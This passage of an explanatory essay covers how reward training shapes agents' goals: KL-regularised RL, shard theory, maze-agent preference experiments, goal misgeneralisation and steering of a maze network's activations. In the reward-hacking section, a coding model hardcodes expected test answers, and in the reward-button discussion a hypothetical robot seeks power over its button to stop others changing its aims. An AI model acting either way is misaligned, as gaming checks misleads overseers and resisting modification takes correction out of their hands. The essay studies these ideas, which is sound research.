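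Even at a very low $\beta$, the starting policy still has some influence. If the alternative had started at 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.25 would bring it only to 0.05, and an alternative that started at zero would stay at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if every action starts with a nonzero probability, every action still has a nonzero probability at the optimum. In the last row of the table, for example, the old habit still has a probability of about 4 in 10,000.

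*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalised Bayesian update, in which the starting policy is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as evidence. It also notes that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so a trained policy may not reach the optimum.

Some engineers periodically reset the reference during training, so that the penalty applies to movement away from the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. Four rounds at a $\beta$ of 1 would take the alternative from 0.10 to 0.86, although each round alone changes the policy much less. In experiments, the two methods achieved matching scores from the reward model, a network that stands in for the intended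 reward. But resetting achieved a significantly higher true reward, which the formula cannot explain.

Without a KL penalty, training can greatly narrow a policy's behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to the objective of maximising expected reward itself. The KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing its cause, so engineers have to tune the penalty's weight, $\beta$, carefully.

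The formula applies to one situation at a time, so the policy's behaviour in situations outside its training still depends on how the network generalises. The formula describes a policy that favours high-reward actions, but it does not imply that the policy represents reward or aims at it.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is an attempt to describe the kind of agent this process produces. An overview on LessWrong describes it as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules relate to learned values. In their account of people, Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns mostly by predicting its inputs, and that innate reward circuits reinforce some of what it does. In his AXRP interview, Pope compares this to a language model, which gets most of its abilities from prediction and then comparatively little direction from reinforcement learning.

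The main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* also discusses, is a baby who likes juice. She gets some in her mouth, and the taste of sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment, the process that determines what a reward strengthens, makes the steps that led to the juice more likely in similar situations. At first this produces little more than a reflex to grab a juice pouch when she sees one.

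The baby is also learning to predict her surroundings, so she can learn to represent juice that is out of sight. One day, with juice behind her, she happens to turn round, sees it and grabs it. The reward strengthens both grabbing the juice and turning round when she believes juice is behind her. Her tendency to turn now depends on where she believes the juice is, not only on what she sees. Through more steps like this, she could learn to make a movement because she predicts it will bring juice into view, which is a crude form of planning.

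Other shards form at the same time, including one for being near friendly adults. A baby who kept turning between the juice and the adult would reach neither, so reinforcement favours sticking to one plan. Pope and Turner describe how shards determine the plan as "bidding". Each active shard influences planning in ways that have led to its kind of outcome before. The juice shard might do this by bringing juice to mind while the baby decides what to do.

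The baby's early reflex is a drive whose strength depends on the situation. Once she plans, she also evaluates courses of action, though which outcomes count in her choice still depends on which shards are active. Shard theory offers an account of how an agent might come to evaluate plans and where its standards for comparing them come from, so it is not simply a rival to the hypothesis of evaluated plans.

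Pope and Turner think that genes do little to specify particular values. Critics point out that some attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable. The reply is that genes can affect how a brain learns without encoding what it learns. Mathematical ability is also heritable, for example, but the genome probably doesn't encode any mathematics.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

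Turner argues that an agent trained to get reward usually will not want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A person who was a reward optimiser would choose the rewarding brain signal over the pizza that normally causes it.

Turner argues that what reward strengthens depends on what the agent is responding to when the reward arrives. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens its responses to those things. If the robot was instead putting trash away because that leads to reward, training would strengthen its pursuit of reward. But if the room has blue walls, the robot could equally have been acting in order to see them. Turner sees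 no reason to favour either goal in advance.

A robot that later works out what the button does may still leave it alone. If it aims to put trash away, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so it would put away less trash. Pope adds that such a robot might still want power over the button, to stop others from changing its aims rather than to get reward.

Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to an action. He corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. For example, if the wall above the four-feature mouse had a weight of zero, the wall played no part in the mouse's decision to go right, but its weight still grows because the wall was there when the reward came.

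One objection to Turner is based on theorems showing that some learning algorithms are certain to find the policy with the most reward. According to this objection, if seizing the reward button yields the most reward, the agent will end up doing it. Turner replies that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive, and that the same reasoning would show that people are bound to cross the world for cocaine if it is rewarding enough.

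A more serious objection is that training selects for high reward, whatever the agent responds to at first. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training cannot favour seeking reward over seeking red. However, the more varied the training, the fewer things always accompany reward. An agent will not succeed at both solving mazes and writing sonnets by seeking red objects, whereas reward is common to every task. Turner accepts that broad training may strengthen reward-directed thinking for this reason, but he points out that it selects equally for agents that just do the tasks.

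His argument shows that reward *need not* become the goal, but it is much weaker support for predicting that it will not. He expected generally intelligent agents to acquire some weaker values concerning reward, and he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. An agent built to search for moves with high predicted reward is a different case, because its designers have made it choose moves by their predicted reward.

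Examples of "reward hacking" do not show whether a model is pursuing reward itself. A coding model that writes the expected test answers directly into a program gets reward in an unintended way, but it might be pursuing reward or it might have learned to make tests pass. To tell which, an experimenter would have to offer the model a way to get reward without passing tests.

### Loose terms and missing mechanisms

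Pope and Turner did not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network. If every reinforced influence on behaviour counts as a shard, then shards explain whatever a trained agent does, and the theory is open to the charge of emptiness that Reid brought against the strongest motive. Its defenders agree that it needs more precision but deny that it is compatible with everything, because a shard must come from past reinforcement and be active in situations like the reinforced ones. Before the study of the maze network, Turner also used the idea informally to make a prediction that could have failed, that the mouse would tend to head for the top-right region and look for the cheese once there.

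Pope and Turner do not say how shards' bids combine, and the same bids can lead to opposite choices under different rules. Suppose a juice shard bids 2 for reaching towards the juice, while two other shards each bid 1.5 for turning to an adult. If bids for the same action are added and the totals are used as logits, turning to the adult leads by 1 and the baby does so with probability 0.73. If the baby first picks one shard by applying softmax to the three bids and then follows it, the probability of turning to the adult is 0.55. If the highest bid always wins, the baby always reaches for the juice.

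The theory also doesn't fully explain how the baby's first reflexes develop into the mature agent, in which shards are supposed to influence a planner and even bargain with one another. A critic can fairly ask whether shards that bargain are just small agents, which would leave the original question about agents unanswered. The example of the baby turning around for juice shows how a reflex can come to depend on a prediction, but not how a planner settles a conflict between shards. The theory's proponents have acknowledged that this remains to be worked out.

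Psychology gives shard theory some support. *shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what researchers know about conditioning, in which learning depends on associations with particular circumstances. But it also finds that the theory neglects top-down influences, such as reflection, that could lead someone to apply a lesson well beyond the circumstances in which they learned it.

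Another complaint is that shard theory only redescribes function approximation, which is the fitting of an adjustable function to data. Any trained network responds differently to different inputs, so the claim that its tendencies depend on context is nothing new. The LessWrong overview describes the theory as "simply applying the modern ML lens" to how agents acquire values, which comes close to inviting this complaint.

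### Turning shards into testable claims

Translating the idea of shards into claims about network structure answers part of the complaint. On this reading, shards are loosely coupled subnetworks. Each produces a kind of behaviour that earned reward in the past, and becomes more active the more the present situation resembles the rewarded ones. Their outputs then compete through something like softmax. A network could easily fail to fit this description. It might use most of its computation to identify which familiar situation it is in, then produce the one action that goes with it, with no competition between actions. Or it might be a single circuit in which every reward slightly changes the probabilities of all the actions and no part is specific to one tendency.

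Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed on whether training produces separate circuits. In some image classifiers, detectors for simple shapes feed into detectors for many different objects, which looks more like one interconnected circuit. In language models, researchers have isolated fairly separate circuits for particular jobs, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Neither finding shows what reward does to a policy, so researchers have had to look directly for shards in reward-trained networks, beginning with the maze-solving mouse.

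Several authors have tried to split shard theory into claims that can be true or false independently of each other. Some of these claims do not mention shards.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A tendency is active mainly in situations like those in which it earned reward | Rewarding an action in one situation strengthens it just as much in unrelated ones |
| Separate parts of the network produce separate tendencies | Disabling any part that affects one tendency disrupts the others equally |
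| Active tendencies combine by adding to the logits | Two tendencies that favour the same action have no more effect than the stronger one alone |
| The order of training affects which goals an agent acquires | Agents with the same experiences in different orders end up with the same goals |
| Reward does not become the agent's main goal | The agent abandons the task whenever it can get the reward without it |

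The claim about context has the most support from the mathematics of training, because a small update affects behavior in other situations to the extent that they share features with the trained one. But the claim could also be true of a network whose parts are thoroughly entangled. Such an agent would behave as though it had drives whose strengths varied with the situation, and an observer might predict its behavior well by estimating those strengths. An engineer still couldn't remove one drive by removing a part of the network, because no separate part would correspond to it.

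## Predicting an agent's choices from its training history

If reward builds drives according to consistent rules, someone who knows an agent's training should be able to predict its choices in new situations. Brown and Young tested this on maze-running agents whose entire training they controlled. They also measured how well a single order of preference describes each trained agent, which bears directly on the fixed-ranking hypothesis.

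### One or two goals, then unfamiliar pairs

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. During training, an agent earned reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross, placed at random. Some agents trained on a single object. Others continued training in a second stage with a different object as the goal. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

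For the tests, Brown and Young added green, the circle and the hollow diamond, which no agent had pursued in training. Each agent faced each of the 276 pairs of the 24 objects 100 times and could reach either object or neither. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full data set covers 298, including some that trained with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, then

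$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the two-action softmax on a different scale, where one logit equals about 174 points. A lead of 100 points gives A a probability of 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. Because only the difference between scores matters, they can be used to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. If an agent picks A over B 64% of the time, and B over C equally often, it should pick A over C 76% of the time. Brown and Young treated "reaching neither" as another option with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent mostly ignores that object.

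To test the scores, the researchers fitted them to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly identified the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Across the held-out pairs, the predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. This meets the requirement that Reid's objection sets for any claim about the strongest drive, because the choice being predicted was not used to measure the strengths.

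The result supports a mostly stable order of preference. If an agent's pull towards red crosses had depended heavily on the alternative, its choices in some pairs would have predicted its choices in others poorly. However, even with a separate score for every object and every agent, the observed frequencies differed from the fitted ones by an average KL divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.368 if all outcomes are treated as equally likely and about 0.01 expected from chance variation over 100 episodes. Some of the behaviour therefore does not fit a single scale, or at least not one that must also account for how often the agents reached neither object.

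Brown and Young varied little besides which objects were in the maze. They did not block the route to an object, offer three objects at once, or change what happened when the agent reached one. The scores also average over wall layouts and positions, so a stable ranking of the objects is compatible both with drives whose weights depend on the situation and with planning.

### What earlier training leaves behind

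Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued each colour and shape by averaging its scores over all the objects with that feature. Shape usually outweighed colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black goals chose by shape. The bias towards shape may be peculiar to convolutional networks, which these agents used to process images. Earlier studies had found that such networks tend to classify by shape rather than colour.

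Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to pursue crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young confirmed the pattern by comparing agents whose training differed only in the feature of interest, such as whether the first goal was blue. The persistence is less surprising given that the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal, so the agent never reached a blue diamond without being rewarded.

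An existing value can also block the learning of a new one. When an agent that already pursued one red object was trained on a red cross, it ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. The order of training stages can matter when two goals share a feature, because the second goal's new features tend to gain less value. When the goals had no features in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

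The agents' rewards during training fit this explanation. When the goal changed, reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals it did not drop, because the agent was already heading for a feature of the new goal.

### The likeness to conditioning

Psychologists know this second effect from experiments on animals, and they too call it blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. If a tone then accompanies the light and the food arrives as before, the rat learns little about the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this by making learning depend on the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that the cues already predict. After each trial, the strength $V_i$ of every cue present changes by

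$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ reflects how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate for the reward, and $\lambda$ is the greatest total strength that the reward can support. The sum runs over all the cues present. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the light already has a strength of 1, the bracket is zero and the tone gains no strength.

The same rule predicts overshadowing. If the light and the tone both start with zero strength and are trained together, and the light is twice as noticeable, the light ends with two thirds of the strength and the tone with one third. These agents seem to learn about a red cross in much the same way, with most of the value going to its shape.

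### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young turned these observations into a method of prediction, which they call latent policy gradients. An agent's real network has 4.8 million parameters. The method replaces it with a miniature agent that has only ten adjustable numbers, the latent variables $w$, matching the four colours and six shapes. If $\phi$ lists an object's features, the object's value is

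$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The table of numbers $S$, called the saliency matrix, sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over into others. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the miniature agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Simulated training then adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

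The entropy $h(p)$ is greatest when $p$ is one half, so the second term favours a less certain agent. Differentiating with respect to the goal's value gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = (1 - \tau v)\, p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears in the policy gradient for two actions. The bracketed term acts like the one in the Rescorla–Wagner model, since it shrinks as the value rises and reaches zero at $v = 1/\tau$. Without the entropy term, the value would keep rising forever, but more and more slowly.

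The best-fitting $\tau$ is 0.698. At this setting, learning stops at a value of 1.43, where the miniature agent reaches its goal 81% of the time. This $\tau$ summarizes how effective training was. The agents' actual training algorithm also included an entropy bonus, but its weight was only 0.01.

The simulation takes 100 small steps for each stage of an agent's training, and the second stage starts from the final latent variables of the first. It then predicts the test choices by applying softmax to the values of the two objects and a value of zero for "neither". An outer round of fitting adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value to match about 82,000 observed combinations of agent and pair. All 298 agents share the resulting 57 numbers, so the simulated agents differ only in their training histories.

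### Two stages worked through

Suppose every feature learns equally fast, learning one feature doesn't change the values of others, all values start at zero and $\tau$ is 0.5. Training on a goal then stops when the goal's value reaches 2. An agent trained on a red diamond ends the first stage with red and diamond worth 1 each.

The goal now changes to a red cross. Red is already worth 1 and cross is worth 0, so the new goal is 1 short of its target. The two features split the increase equally, which brings red to 1.5 and cross to 0.5. Diamond stays at 1 because no diamond appears in the second stage.

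This agent then takes a test where it can go to a green diamond or a green cross. Green adds nothing to either, and the diamond scores 0.5 higher. If the agent goes to one of them, it picks the diamond with probability 0.62, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Chance of choosing the green diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
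| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row the goals share no feature, so the cross gains its full value and reversing the stages would change nothing.

In the fitted model, cross gains value about twice as fast as red, and red gains it somewhat faster than diamond. Cross therefore accounts for about two thirds of the value of a red cross, while red accounts for more than half the value of a red diamond. This reproduces the contrast between the two real agents.

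### How much the history explains

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler and more elaborate ones by the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices.

| Model | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Pairwise combinations of features, no spillover | 0.161 |
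| No spillover between features | 0.177 |
| Last stage of training only | 0.204 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |

The model did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting (0.153). When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted two-stage agents with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that uses only the last stage. Over all three outcomes, the full model identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 90% obtained from an agent's own choices.

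Leaving out the first training stage makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects them. This only modestly supports the shard-theory claim that order affects which goals an agent acquires. Order has an effect for goals that share a feature, but it explains little across all the agents. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture this effect. They also trained each agent only once, so its scores reflect chance variation in that run as well as its training history.

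The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Fitting ten feature values to each agent and adding them gives a divergence of 0.125, compared with 0.092 for fitting a separate score to each of the 24 objects. Adding feature values therefore accounts for most of what a single scale can explain. As with the woman deciding whether to go out, two weaker drives can together outweigh a stronger one, so an agent can rank objects consistently without always acting on its strongest drive.

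### How rarely training must separate two goals

If a red cross is the only object in the maze, the agent gets the same reward whether it pursues red things or crosses. Langosco and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity behind goal misgeneralisation. Adding a distractor that shares only one of these features can make the agent learn them at different rates. In the miniature agent, each update raises the weights on the goal's features in proportion to the chance of missing the goal, and lowers the weights on the distractor's features in proportion to the chance of choosing the distractor. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and the agent is equally likely to reach the cross, the diamond, or neither. The weight on cross then rises by 2/3 of a unit and the weight on diamond falls by 1/3. Red belongs to both objects, so its weight rises by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, half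 as much as the weight on cross.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures how often training must include such a contrast. In its Cheese in the Corner game, a mouse moves through a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere in a fraction of the training mazes, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under ordinary training, which draws mazes from a fixed mix, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them.

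A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. Its training levels had few keys and many chests, and agents tested with plenty of keys collected more than they could use. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they didn't try anything lower.

Rare exceptions may fail to correct the agent. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the goals call for different behavior in only 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets only within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse, though it won't necessarily do so.

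Noticeability affects which goal an agent learns, as it does with Brown and Young's shapes and colours. In the dish game, the network received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When it received one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly reliable even when few levels separated the dish from the cheese. Longer training also helped a little. When 0.1% of levels separated the two, agents gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. With still fewer such levels, ordinary training did not perform as well even after 1.5 billion steps as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

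### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. An algorithm that favours high-regret levels will therefore keep presenting levels with the cheese outside the corner as long as the mouse ignores it.

The ideal version of this training looks for the minimax-regret policy, the one with the smallest worst-case expected regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if a policy can observe the whole level and comes within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for every mix of levels in the game. A policy that gives up more than $\varepsilon$ of the cheese reward to reach the corner cannot come that close to the minimum,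 however rare the exceptions were in training.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return works much worse than choosing those with the highest regret. In the corner game, the lowest-return rule led to about 80% of the stored levels being mazes where walls cut off the cheese. The mouse learned nothing from these mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better.

Practical methods only approximate the ideal. One method stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced one also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels separated the cheese from the corner. The editing method, given exact regrets from a program that solved each level, was robust in all three games at every nonzero fraction of such levels tested. With no separating levels, it needed edits that could create them,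 for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Exact regret is seldom available outside such simple games. It can be estimated more realistically by comparing the agent's current return with the best return that training has produced in that level. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well in the separating levels by luck, so the estimate understated how much better they could have done. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

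Even when regret-based training leads the mouse to the cheese, that doesn't show whether the mouse compares routes. Some of the trained mice also failed when the cheese was in particular squares. And the approach relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels that distinguish the goals, where a designer is likely to have specified it badly.

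## What decides where maze-solving agents go

Brown and Young's stable preference scores average over many wall layouts, so they don't show how the layout of a particular maze affects an agent's choice. Researchers have examined this more closely in the mouse trained to find cheese, and have also changed the activity inside its network to find out which parts affect where it goes.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

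Langosco and colleagues built the cheese maze to test Evan Hubinger's idea that an agent may learn to go to a place instead of an object if the object is always in that place during training. The reward was correct, so a mouse that walks past the cheese to an empty corner scores badly. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it.

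Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach skills that work in new environments, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues think that most real problems meet both conditions, though an agent may still learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn the substitute goal if that goal is easier to learn, for instance because the agent achieves it more often.

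To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in a new environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum is over possible goals $R$. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take this path, multiplied by the prior probability of $R$. The second sum does the same for "devices", which are fixed rules for moving that need not serve any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and the first sum is larger on average.

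Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute in more complex environments.

A substitute goal can be a feature such as colour rather than a place. In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the only way to the gem led through the line. This agent followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually did the opposite.

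For the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks and varied the size of the region that could contain the cheese, from the corner square alone to the top-right fifteen-by-fifteen squares. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because with a larger region, the mouse can't get the reward just by going to the corner and also has to find the cheese once it gets there.

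In the comments on an earlier post by Mini and colleagues, one participant argues against the view that training selects the goal that earns the most reward, with the network's biases only breaking ties. The participant notes that a mouse that always went to the cheese would earn full reward in the five-by-five version, unlike one that always went to the corner, yet the trained mouse does neither reliably. Another participant doubts that anyone holds this view, since it implies that training would nearly always select a network that simply memorised its training data.

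The result is stronger evidence against a single learned goal than against selection by reward. A mouse that heads for the top right and then for any cheese nearby would also earn nearly full reward in training. So selection by reward could produce both tendencies together, even though neither would earn full reward alone.

### Five thousand forks

Mini and colleagues ran the network trained with the five-by-five region once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the routes to the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

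They then tried to predict the outcome from three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner in a straight line ($d_1$), from the fork to the cheese along the path ($d_2$), and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line ($d_3$). The method was logistic regression, which has the same form as the softmax with two actions:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

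They fitted the numbers $b_0$ to $b_3$ on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. The average accuracy was 82.4%, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was longer.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
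| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except fork to cheese along the path | 81.9% |
| All except fork to cheese in a straight line | 81.7% |

This is evidence against a fixed ranking of the cheese and corner drives. If the mouse had the same chance of choosing the cheese in every maze, no measurement of the maze could improve on the 71.4%. Some of the remaining errors may come from chance, because the mouse samples its moves.

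The researchers recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the fork. A longer path gives a mouse that samples its moves more chances to stray, so path length could affect whether it reaches the cheese even if it has no effect on the choice at the fork. But Mini and colleagues found that the network's action probabilities favoured the cheese much less when only the path was longer, which straying cannot explain.

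The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner had the most effect on accuracy. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the mouse goes four squares off its route to that corner to get cheese. In another, it will not go two squares off its route for cheese that lies farther from the corner. An agent that compared only the effort of reaching the cheese would do the reverse.

Shard theory predicts this effect because cheese near the corner resembles the cheese that earned reward in training. But an agent that evaluated plans could also show it if it gave some value to being near the corner, since cheese there would partly satisfy both goals. The effect shows that the cheese's location changes how strongly it attracts the agent, but not how the network produces that attraction.

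### Whether nearness matters in itself

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is more informative. A mouse that chose routes by how soon they led to reward would ignore this distance, because the time to reach the cheese depends on the path through the maze. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for path distance. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Turner had used shard theory to propose looking for this effect before the project began, so the theory was not fitted to the result.

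The effect is small, though, and hard to isolate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. But the two distances from the fork have a correlation of 0.886, so either can largely substitute for the other in the regression. This makes a small loss of accuracy a poor measure of influence, and it can even give a coefficient the wrong sign. Mini and colleagues checked the signs by repeating the regression with 2,000 random splits of the data and with 200 random subsets of the variables, and the signs of the three coefficients never changed.

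An earlier version of the analysis was less stable. It included the distance from the fork to the corner, and the coefficient had the opposite sign to the one Mini and colleagues expected. They later judged this a statistical artefact. They also report that straight-line distance did not predict the outcome in some regressions on a second set of mazes.

Results from the other networks Langosco and colleagues trained are mixed. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on the thirteen networks trained with regions from three-by-three to fifteen-by-fifteen, with about 550 mazes per network. Path distance and the distance from cheese to corner reduced the chance of reaching the cheese in all thirteen. Straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one. Mini and colleagues say they are confident that path distance influences the mouse's decisions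 but are more cautious about straight-line distance.

There is strong evidence that circumstances change the mouse's choice, but much weaker evidence that the mouse responds to visual nearness itself. If the effect of visual nearness turned out to be an artefact, the remaining effects would be about equally consistent with an agent that evaluates plans and an agent whose drives are weighted by the situation.

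### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network processes a picture through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a grid, called an activation, corresponds roughly to a part of the picture. A layer about halfway through the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven of these channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

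A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves, so the researchers tested whether the eleven channels affect behaviour by resampling their activations. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze, and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the action unchanged, however different the walls are.

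Across 200 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap shows that the location carried by these channels affects the choice. Two different cheese positions can call for the same turn, so the 40% figure doesn't imply that the other 60% were failures. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something besides location.

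A second measure gave a less clear result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese-tracking channels had a greater effect when the cheese's position changed. Mini and colleagues had expected a bigger difference. However, the average includes all the squares where the mouse has only one sensible move, so it gives little weight to forks, where a change matters most.

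### Redirecting the mouse

If these channels guide the mouse by giving the cheese's location, false activations should send it to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a large positive value, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as the mouse in the unedited network sometimes ignores the cheese.

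To measure how well this worked, they used the average probability per step of the direct path to a target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the right step from each square on the path. Taking the $t$-th root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all possible targets, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These averages can make the control seem better than it is. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. In both cases, it could also arrive after a few wrong turns.

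Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. That is plausible, but the edits may also have worked less well because hand-made changes poorly imitate the activations that real cheese produces.

Edits were less successful when the target was far from the route to the top-right corner. They still made the mouse more likely to reach such targets, but it was less likely to reach them to begin with. The mouse's usual tendency to go to the corner therefore seems to compete with the edit, as it does with real cheese.

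Mini and colleagues also made broader edits using whole sets of activations. They recorded the activations with the mouse at its starting square, both with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test of 100 mazes. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing the activations for a maze with those for a version whose top-right end reached higher. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the top-right corner.

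In at least some mazes, applying both edits together produced both effects, although the researchers had expected the edits to interfere with each other. The result fits the idea that training built partly separate mechanisms for the cheese and the corner. It doesn't show that they are completely separate, since the effects of two inputs to a single mechanism could also add up.

### A belief or a motivation

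A commenter on the earlier post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If someone tells you that the biscuits are in the kitchen and you go there, your belief about the biscuits has changed, but you don't want them any more than before. Similarly, editing channel 55 could send the mouse to the wrong place without changing what it pursues.

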